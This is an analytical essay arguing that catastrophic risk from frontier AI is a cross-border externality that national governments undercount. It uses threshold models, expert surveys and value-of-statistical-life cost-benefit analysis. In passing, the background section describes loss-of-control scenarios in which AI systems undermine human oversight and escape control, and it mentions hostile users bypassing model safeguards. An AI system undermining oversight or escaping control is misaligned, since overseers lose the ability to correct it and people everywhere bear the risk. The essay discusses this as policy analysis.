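# Catastrophic AI risk as a cross-border externality that national regulation undercounts

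## Background: how a risk regulated by one country is borne by all

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes death or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The debate about it centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The few companies that build these models answer mainly to the governments of the United States and China, but a catastrophe could harm people in every country. The argument that national regulation takes too little account of this risk rests on a few ideas from economics.

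### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no say in the decision and who are not compensated for the cost or charged for the benefit. For example, a factory dumps dye into a river and does $15 million of damage a year to the people downstream. A filter would cost $4 million a year, much less than the damage, but the owner would pay for it and get nothing back, so the owner does not buy it. A government can change this by charging the owner $15 million a year for the pollution or by making the factory liable for the damage. Economists call this internalising the cost, which means making the decision-maker bear or count a cost that would otherwise fall on others.

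Now suppose the river crosses a border, so that $3 million of the damage falls in the factory's own country and $12 million in the next one. A government that counts only damage to its own residents will set the charge at $3 million. The owner will pay it and keep polluting, because the filter still costs more, even though the regulator has done its job competently. If the domestic damage were $5 million instead, the charge would exceed the price of the filter. The owner would then install it, and the neighbouring country would get clean water even though the government had ignored the damage there. So leaving out a cost does harm only when counting it would have changed the decision.

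A public good is non-rival, so one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, so nobody can be shut out of it. A levee, for example, keeps every house on the flood plain dry, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. Each household therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to build it, which economists call free-riding. A lower chance of a worldwide AI catastrophe has both properties on a global scale, since it protects people in every country and protecting some does not reduce the protection of others. Some safety work does not have both properties, since a company can keep a safety technique secret, and global public goods come in several types that suffer from free-riding to different degrees.

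### What could go wrong, and how likely experts think it is

Two routes to catastrophe get most of the attention. One is misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon or attack the computer systems that run a power grid. The other is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which draws on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that for this to happen, a system would have to be able to undermine oversight, be inclined to do so, and operate in a setting that gave it the opportunity. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, and they found experts divided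 over whether such scenarios are plausible at all.

Nobody can measure the probability of an event like this, so the available numbers are opinions. The largest survey, from 2023, reached 2,778 AI researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates its result for a question that 1,321 of them answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts in May and June 2026, asking for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people before a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Its organisers concede that most people who attend such a summit already believe the danger is serious. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds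 of AI risk, over several rounds in which the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers.

| Survey | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | Median 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
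| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2100 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, range 5–95% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic mitigations |

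Differing definitions probably explain much of the wide gap between the two estimates for 2030. Saeri and colleagues count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's question requires roughly 800 million deaths. Individuals' estimates vary even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%, and warns that many of these people give no date and mean different things by "doom".

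### Two layers of uncounted harm

The first layer of the externality is between a developer and everyone else. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company has less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Lawsuits only partly correct this. Responsibility is spread over the developer, the firms that build applications on the model and the people who use them, and it is unclear how existing liability law would divide it. Liability is also limited because a company can lose no more than it owns, and no lawsuit could follow human extinction.

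The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw the same split. On five-point scales, they typically rated members of the public 4 or 5 for vulnerability to AI risks and only 2 or 3 for responsibility for addressing them. They rated developers of general-purpose models 4 or 5 for responsibility and 3 or 4 for vulnerability. When developers and the public are in the same country, a national government can deal with this split, as it can with a factory that pollutes a river within its borders. Regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules can all make developers account for harms that now fall on others. The European Union, California and South Korea have each passed laws that begin to do this.

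The second layer lies between the regulator and the rest of the world. A regulator answers to one country's people. It bears part of the risk because its own citizens would also die in a global catastrophe, but it counts deaths abroad only if it chooses to. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If a catastrophe killed without regard to nationality, about 96% of the deaths would occur elsewhere, whether the probability of the catastrophe was 1% or 25%. The probability does affect whether the domestic deaths alone justify the filter.

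Competition between states makes the second layer worse. Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and Bengio and colleagues expect them to hesitate over safety measures that slow domestic developers, particularly when they think other countries are not taking similar steps. Better enforcement at home does not help, because a regulator could make developers pay in full for every domestic injury and still leave out the foreign ones.

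### Where the developers are, and who can give them orders

As of late 2026, the leading Western AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner, so both governments have some power over it. China's developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Smaller developers are based in France (Mistral), Canada (Cohere), South Korea (Naver and LG) and the United Arab Emirates (G42).

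By most measures, AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2%, according to figures reproduced by Bengio and colleagues. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, found that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China 15%. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, with data up to August 2026, attributes nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models to the two countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

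Hardware gives a few other places some leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The European Union's leverage over foreign developers comes from its market. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters thought that the EU AI Act's Article 93 powers, due to take effect in August 2026, gave a government its earliest plausible chance to restrict a new model. But power over sales in Europe is weaker than power over the developer, because the EU can keep a model off its market but cannot stop a company from training it in California or protect Europeans from what somebody does with it in a third country.

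A country with authority over an AI developer can restrict the use of its models abroad, as the United States did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply with the order, which also covered its own foreign employees, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in the world.

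The controls lasted about two weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos first, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the government's work with Anthropic as ensuring "alignment" with US interests. The government's stated worry was that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. So the episode is good evidence that the US government can restrict access to these models, but only weak evidence about whose interests it considers when it does.

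Two things could loosen this control. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall them after release. Some capabilities are also getting cheaper to achieve. Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A government that firmly controls one year's most advanced models may have much less control over the same capabilities a few years later.

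### Harm across borders and the price of coordination

Bengio and colleagues treat cross-border harm as one of ten challenges that make AI risk hard to manage. Companies often deploy a system far from the country where they built it, and the harm may occur in a country that had no part in building or deploying it. They write that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities, firms that relocate to escape strict rules, and large differences in governments' ability to regulate. They do not quantify the externality.

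Strict domestic rules give a country little protection from AI risks that originate abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how harmful data and model outputs can enter the training of later systems and so spread a fault across several jurisdictions. Security flaws spread even more easily. They "don't map neatly onto state borders", as the technology expert Samm Sacks told Capelouto (2026) in *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety*. An engineered pandemic would cross borders by ordinary infection, and there is no obvious reason why a border would contain an AI system that had escaped human control.

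Smaller AI disasters may harm only one country. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a failed power grid may well hurt only the country that runs it. The case for a cross-border externality is therefore strongest for the largest catastrophes, but there is the least evidence about how likely those are.

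A risk that crosses borders does not necessarily need an international rule. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination limits national sovereignty and can mean long negotiations between governments that want different things. It also leaves countries less room to try different rules and learn which work, or to fit the rules to their own institutions. Their report makes no policy recommendations, and they leave open where the benefits of coordination outweigh these drawbacks.

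### The argument in four premises

The case that national regulation undercounts catastrophic AI risk comes down to this:

1. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would cross borders.
2. Only a few states control the development of frontier AI.
3. Governments count mainly the harms and benefits to their own people.
4. So even competent national rules leave part of the risk uncounted.

The sections on nuclear accidents and on the law of cross-border harm test the first premise against past disasters. The second premise is hardest to defend when a country considers acting alone to restrict frontier AI. If the restriction only moved development abroad, it would show that a country can host the developers without controlling the technology.

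The third premise raises a factual question and an ethical one. The wording of AI laws and the oversight of dangerous pathogen research are relevant to the factual question. A separate section covers the ethical question of whether a government may value foreign lives less than domestic ones.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth claim. It follows from the other three, but it does not determine how much of the risk goes uncounted or how often counting it would change a decision. The comparison of national gains with shared risks covers the size of this gap, and the section on purely self-interested governments discusses how much of it would close even if governments had no concern for foreigners. The sections on public goods and climate change discuss whether free-riding would also hold back safety efforts, and the section on research funding covers what governments should pay for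 if it does.

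## National gains and shared risks: when a government accepts too much danger

A home state is the country with legal authority over a frontier developer. A government that ignores foreign deaths will accept more risk, but it may also ignore foreign benefits, which would lead it to accept less. How much leaving foreigners out distorts its decisions therefore depends on who receives the gains from AI. A short model shows when the two effects cancel out.

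### Two thresholds for one project

Suppose a developer asks its home state for permission to build a new frontier model. The project would give each home citizen a gain worth *g* and each foreigner a gain worth *f*. It would also add a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs every person in the world *L*. All three amounts are in money, so *L* is very large if the catastrophe kills people.

Under domestic-only counting, a government looks only at harms and benefits to its own residents or citizens. Each of them gains *g* and has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. The national threshold is the probability at which the two are equal, and above it the project is no longer worthwhile for the home population:

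*p* = *g* / *L*

A government that counted everyone would add up the gains of both groups and compare the total with the expected loss to the whole world. The two are equal at the global threshold:

*p* = (home population × *g* + foreign population × *f*) / (world population × *L*)

Both formulas assume that people get the gain whether or not the catastrophe happens, which makes little difference when *p* is small.

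The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the American population at 342.6 million in July 2026 and the world's at 8.2 billion, so Americans are about 4.2% of humanity. Suppose the project is worth $10,000 to each American and nothing to anyone else. A reasonable figure for *L* is the value of a statistical life, the amount a government uses to value small reductions in the risk of death that add up to one expected life saved. The US Department of Transportation set this at $11.8 million for 2021, and Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses the same figure. The national threshold is then $10,000 divided by $11.8 million, or about 1 in 1,200. For the global threshold, the same total gain of $3.4 trillion is divided among all 8.2 billion people at risk, which gives $418 per person. The threshold falls to about 1 in 28,000, which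 is 24 times stricter than the national one.

As with the factory's filter, the gap matters only if it changes the decision, and here it does so only when the real risk lies between those two numbers. At a risk of 1 in 100, even a government that cared only about Americans should refuse the project, and at 1 in a million, even one that cared about everyone should allow it. At 1 in 5,000, the United States would approve a project that the world as a whole should turn down.

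Now suppose that foreigners also gain $10,000 each. The average gain is then the same worldwide as in the United States, so both thresholds are 1 in 1,200. The American government still ignores about 96% of the deaths, but it also ignores about 96% of the benefits. These omissions cancel out when gains per person are equal, so there is no externality in risk-taking and the government happens to make the right decision.

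The gap between the national and global thresholds grows if the project makes foreigners worse off, for instance by taking their jobs. If each foreigner loses $200, the global threshold drops to about 1 in 52,000, and the national threshold is 44 times as high instead of 24. If each loses about $436, the global threshold reaches zero. The world would then be better off without the project even if it were perfectly safe, but the national threshold would still be 1 in 1,200.

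### Counting losses by income

These calculations treat every death as an equal loss. But rich people pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk, so valuing lives by willingness to pay gives more weight to deaths in rich countries. If *L* is proportional to income, the American share of the losses equals the American share of world output, which is $32.6 trillion out of $128 trillion, or 25.5%, on the International Monetary Fund's figures for 2026. The gap when foreigners gain nothing then shrinks from 24 times to 3.9 times. Whether a government may value lives this way is an ethical question for a later section.

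The model reduces to one rule. The national threshold divided by the global threshold equals the home state's share of the gains divided by its share of the losses. For the United States, this gives:

| US share of the gains | National threshold relative to global, losses counted by lives | The same, losses counted by income |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 times as high | 3.9 times as high |
| 50% | 12 times as high | 2 times as high |
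| 25.5% | 6 times as high | Equal |
| 10% | 2.4 times as high | 0.4 times as high |
| 4.2% | Equal | 0.16 times as high |

Where the ratio is below one, the home state is too cautious.

Smaller home states have larger gaps. China has about 1.4 billion people, so its gap by lives is at most about 6 times unless foreigners lose from the project. For a country of 10 million, the gap could be 820 times. A small country also divides the gains among fewer people. The $3.4 trillion in the example would be worth about $343,000 to each citizen of a country of 10 million, and at the same *L* its government could accept a risk of almost 3%. So a developer that moved to a small country might find a government willing to accept far more danger, even if that government valued its own citizens' lives as highly as the United States does.

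### When most of the harm falls abroad

A government has less reason to avoid a catastrophe if its own people are better protected than everyone else. If the United States had stockpiled vaccines, for example, an engineered pandemic might harm the average American only a tenth as much as the average foreigner. The American share of the losses would then fall from 4.2% to about 0.4%. If all the gains went to Americans, the gap would grow from 24 times to 230 times, and the national threshold in the $10,000 example would rise from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 120.

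If a catastrophe would harm no Americans, there is no national threshold, because a government that counted only Americans would accept any probability of it, up to certainty, in return for any gain. A cyberattack on hospitals in countries that are slow to fix software flaws comes close to this case, as does a weapon that its owner expects to use only abroad. Human extinction is the opposite case. It would cross borders, but a government's concern for its own people protects foreigners more from extinction than from any other outcome.

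A limit on each person's risk would remove the need to compare gains. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites one that the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power. Starr set the upper bound at the level of risk people normally accept in ordinary life, about 1 death per 10,000 people per year. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, this means an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, which is the same for every government. If the limit covered foreigners as well, it would also protect them from a disaster that spared the home state. But it ignores what people get in return for the risk, and across the whole world it would still permit 820,000 expected deaths a year. The paper criticizes AI developers for now setting their own limits without the democratic deliberation it argues such decisions need.

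### Paying for safety is a separate problem

The model so far covers a government's decision to allow or forbid a risky project, but a government can also decide whether to pay for safety. Suppose the home state would pay the whole cost of a research programme that would lower the probability of catastrophe by *d*. The home state gains if the cost is below *d* × home population × *L*, and the world gains if it is below *d* × world population × *L*. Neither *g* nor *f* appears in these conditions, so the world's limit stays at 24 times the home state's by lives, or 3.9 times by income, however countries share the gains from AI.

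A programme that removes a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying is worth about $4 billion to Americans if each life is valued at $11.8 million. It is worth $97 billion to the world if every life has that value, or $16 billion if the value varies with income. A $10 billion programme is therefore worth funding on either global estimate, but not on the American one. Shulman and Thornley make the same point with a $1 trillion package that is too expensive for the United States alone, on their conservative figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

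Sharing AI's profits with the rest of the world could make a home state's risk-taking less excessive without giving the state any more reason to fund safety research. Even if every country gained equally from AI, the home state would still bear the whole cost of that research, while the protection would go to everyone.

Some safety measures fall between these two cases. If a government delays a model's release by six months, foreigners also wait for any benefits. If it requires expensive testing, developers may pass part of the cost on to foreign customers. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the company's listing documents. If its customers paid for a testing rule in proportion to what they spend, Americans would bear about two-thirds of the cost, and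 the gap by lives would fall from 24 times to 16.

### Who captures the gains so far

Developers' profits would mostly benefit the home state, but so far developers have made little profit. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The investment research firm Sacra, in its profile *Anthropic*, puts the company's operating loss for the first nine months of the year at $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. OpenAI lost $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to press reports of its audited accounts cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

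A government can collect little corporate tax from companies that operate at a loss, but it can still tax their employees' pay and their suppliers' profits. Many of those suppliers are American. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, and Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing in nine months. Investors evidently expect large profits later, since they valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Part of those profits will go abroad, because Anthropic's investors include state-owned funds from Singapore and Qatar.

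Consumers have gained much more than developers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 1,900 American users in March 2026, asking whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The economists estimated that the average user would want $124.50 a month. Across 115 million adult users, that is $172 billion a year, or about $500 per American. By comparison, consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on these tools in 2025. That figure excludes sales to businesses, which are substantial. According to Sacra, customers who spend at least $100,000 a year provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue.

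This benefit is very uneven. Half of users would give up the tools for a month for about $11, so the average reflects a minority who value them highly. Many Americans do not use the tools at all. A government that uses the average as *g* in the model lets some people's large gains justify a risk to everyone, including citizens who gain almost nothing.

Nobody seems to have run the same survey abroad for AI. The nearest comparison covers ten other digital goods, whose total benefit Collis estimates at $2.5 trillion across the countries studied. The United States accounts for $1.29 trillion of that, just over half, but its share would be lower if every country were included.

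The best evidence covering many countries is about time saved at work. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) matched samples of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to occupations. They used Claude's own estimates of the hours it saved, scaled the result up to all AI platforms and valued each hour at local wages. The savings totaled $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, with 96% going to high-income countries. They were worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones.

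If Americans gain at the high-income average, they save about $1.3 trillion a year, or $3,800 per person. That is 48% of the total, or 43% of the $3 trillion that Fan and Nguyen estimate for a larger group of 115 countries. At these shares, the American threshold is 10 to 12 times as high as the global one measured by lives, and a little under twice as high measured by income. For a risk that recurs each year, the American threshold would be about 1 in 3,100, and the global one, measured by lives, would be between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 36,000.

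Valuing time at local wages understates foreign gains, because $100 means more to a Ugandan than to an American. One correction is to measure each person's gain, and the value of their life, as a multiple of their income, so that everyone's death counts equally and so does everyone's 1% raise. Roughly a sixth of the world's people live in high-income countries and a twelfth in low-income ones, so the average person gains a little under 1.2% of income, against 4.2% for an American at the high-income average. The American's gain is then three to four times the average, a much smaller gap than in the 24-to-1 example. This method is probably the fairest way to count lives equally on present data.

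The data have serious weaknesses. China is missing because Anthropic does not operate there. Fan and Nguyen's total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion depending on how they scale up from Claude to other platforms, although that choice does not affect each country's share. Fan and Nguyen also leave open whether workers or their employers keep the value of the time saved.

They also don't count lost jobs, which could make *f* negative in some countries. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, estimated in October 2026 that AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, including jobs that improve as well as those that get worse or disappear. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes this estimate and also reports that growth is becoming more concentrated. The IMF found that 32 countries accounted for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April,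 though it attributed this to a war-related supply shock as well as to demand for AI.

Military advantage is even harder to value. If AI makes one country stronger relative to its rivals, the advantage counts towards *g* for that country and against *f* for its rivals, which widens the gap. The size of the advantage is disputed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that military AI has shown no clear success and has relied more on perception than on suitable capabilities. But a government may accept extra risk for an advantage it only believes it has, because its decision depends on its own estimate of *g*.

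### Could a home state be too cautious?

An objector might say that the model's most alarming case has little to do with how new technology spreads. According to a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century, and the rest went to other people. Most people live outside any given country, so a government that ignores foreigners could be ignoring most of the benefits of AI and blocking projects that the world should want.

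This argument leaves out what the home state's citizens gain as users. Suppose American developers keep 3% of the gains and everyone in the world shares the other 97% equally. Americans then receive 3% as owners and about 4% as users, or about 7% in all. They make up only 4.2% of the world's population, so when harm is counted in lives, the national threshold for acceptable risk is 1.7 times as high as it should be. The United States would be too cautious on this count only if the average foreigner gained more than the average American, and the figures on time saved strongly suggest the opposite.

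The objection is stronger when losses are counted by income. The United States is then too cautious whenever it receives less than 25.5% of the gains, and with a 7% share its threshold would be about a quarter of the global one. Its present share seems to be well above 25.5%, since it accounts for 43% to 48% of the time saved and Americans provide two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue. But these figures are less than three times 25.5%, and they leave out China and most of the value of future AI, so the margin could easily disappear.

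Governments can also be too cautious in individual decisions. The export-control order of June 2026 deprived foreign users of a service they valued, and a government that considered only Americans' interests would have had no reason to weigh that loss.

None of these figures quite measures what the next model would add. Only that addition belongs in *g* and *f*, because the benefits of existing models would mostly continue if a government refused to permit the next one. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the American consumer benefit rose by $56 billion, or about $160 per American, between July 2025 and March 2026, but part of that increase came from new users, who may have gained little from the latest improvements. The next model's gains might also go to different people. If it helped to develop a malaria vaccine that poor countries could afford, most of the benefit would go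 to people outside the United States, because few Americans catch malaria. A government that counted only Americans could then reject a project that would be worth its risk to the world if every life were counted equally.

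## What a government that counts only its own citizens should already do

Human extinction would kill a country's own citizens too, so even a government that cared only about them would have a strong reason to prevent it. If governments do much less than their own citizens' safety justifies, their neglect of foreigners may not be the main problem. This is the most serious objection to the claim that national regulation undercounts AI risk.

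Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the deaths a catastrophe would cause among people alive today are reason enough to act. They are replying to longtermists, who rest much of the case for preventing extinction on the value of future generations.

### Putting a price on a small risk

The argument depends on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, not to avoid certain death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $14.2 million. That is the 2025 figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes.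 American agencies mainly infer the VSL from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. All of these inputs are judgments, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative.

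They propose a ten-year package that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. The items they price come to $319.6 billion, mostly for pandemic prevention and for a network that would monitor water for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would take at most about $10 billion. They assume that the whole package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, and they value that cut as follows:

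1. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year, as if all the costs came at the start and all the benefits after ten years, leaves $646 billion.

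The package therefore passes the test without counting benefits to foreigners. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At that level, with a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits reach $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

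A good result for the package is weak evidence about its AI part, which accounts for only about 3% of the itemised cost. But the AI part can be tested separately. On the conservative figures, a $10 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the programme would need to eliminate about 1/700 of that risk.

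### What domestic-only counting leaves undone

Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure too expensive for the United States alone. It would achieve the same 0.1-point cut, which on their conservative figures is worth $646 billion to Americans. For the whole world, the cut is worth about $2.5 trillion if the value of a life varies with income, and about $15.5 trillion if every life is valued at the American figure. A government that counts only its own citizens would reject every measure that costs more than it is worth to them but less than it is worth to the world.

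Countries could close that gap out of self-interest. The United States would still gain if it paid $600 billion, and other countries would gain by paying the remaining $400 billion, because the cut is worth at least $1.9 trillion to them. But those countries could free-ride instead.

The example depends on a low VSL. At the current VSL of $14.2 million, even with the 7% discount rate, the cut is worth $1.31 trillion to Americans, so the United States should pay for it alone. Counting only Americans would then rule out only measures that cost more than that.

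### Jones's much larger estimate

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of income a purely selfish society should spend on AI risk alone. A typical person divides income between consumption *c* and safety spending *x* so as to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consumption now, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life and *β* discounts the future. Spending lowers the risk, but with diminishing returns:

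*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*) × *δ*₀ + *φ* × *δ*₀ × e^(−*αx*)

In the baseline, the risk without any spending (*δ*₀) is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it (*φ* = 0.5), and Jones sets *α* so that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Each life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. The model gives no weight to future generations and does not include foreigners.

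In Jones's baseline, the best level of spending to reduce the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if the model also includes one future generation the size of the present one. Across 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the average was 8.1%. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, which is over 300 times the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package.

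These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's inputs. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost about $88,000 per person, even if the percentage applies to consumption rather than GDP. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be that the equation includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtracts the cost of only one year.

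Once the model counts the cost of all ten years of spending, the first dollar gives Americans only about 42 cents' worth of safety at the baseline, so the best budget is zero. The share of simulations that justify any spending falls from two-thirds to roughly a sixth. Higher risks can still justify large budgets. With a starting risk of 5%, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year.

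With the correction, counting foreign lives also makes a much bigger difference. The same dollar buys safety worth about $1.65 to the world if lives are valued by income, or about $10 if every life is given the American value. So on Jones's baseline assumptions, a government should spend money on safety if it counts everyone, but not if it counts only Americans.

Shulman and Thornley reach a more favourable result mainly because they assume each dollar buys more than ten times as much risk reduction. Jones's formula may well be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, which could go to the most promising neglected research. But neither paper measures how effective the spending would be.

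Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for society as a whole would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid AI catastrophe, even at the low probabilities they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. This is the most society would give up to eliminate the risk entirely, so it does not show how much a government should spend on measures that only reduce it.

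### Large risks strain the method

Multiplying the $14.2 million VSL by the American population gives $4.9 quadrillion, or about 150 years of American output, which nobody could pay. Martin and Pindyck (2020) warn in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that a VSL applied to a whole country can easily exceed the value of 40 years of its GDP. They still use the VSL to study pandemics, because even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying. The same reasoning supports using the VSL for an AI catastrophe only if the catastrophe is unlikely.

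Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, calculates how the value per life falls as the risk reduction grows. For a person with $60,000 of wealth and a VSL of $10 million, a standard version of the economic model gives:

| Reduction in the risk of dying this year | The person would pay | Value per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $990 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over $9,000 | $9.2 million |
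| 1 in 100 | Over $48,000 | $4.9 million |

Hammitt finds the last row implausible, since few households could give up four-fifths of their wealth. But Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point cut lowers each American's risk by only about 1 in 1,800, and Hammitt's formula reduces the value of a life by about 5% for a change that small. For their preferred 0.5-point cut, the reduction is about 20%, which would lower the benefits from 20 times the cost to about 16. The correction is larger for Jones's opening illustration, in which each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, because Hammitt's method gives less than half that amount.

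The deaths would also come all at once. The 181,500 lives are an average over possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the package makes no difference, and in the other it saves more than 180 million Americans. The VSL gives this the same value as preventing 181,500 separate accidents that each kill one person. Hammitt thinks people plausibly value avoiding dreaded, catastrophic and ambiguous risks more highly, in which case the standard figure is too low. Martin and Pindyck show that people would pay less to avert two catastrophes together than the sum of what they would pay to avert each alone, which suggests a lower value for a government that faces several threats.

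### Would the money reduce the risk?

To defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. It may be, but we have no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, while customers lose about two months' worth of services. If $10 billion could buy even a thousandth of that reduction, it would repay the United States about seven times over on Shulman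 and Thornley's conservative figures. But Gan assumes that safety research reduces the danger, and describes the results as a scenario built from judgments about risk. The model is useful for working out who should pay for safety research, but it is not evidence that the research works.

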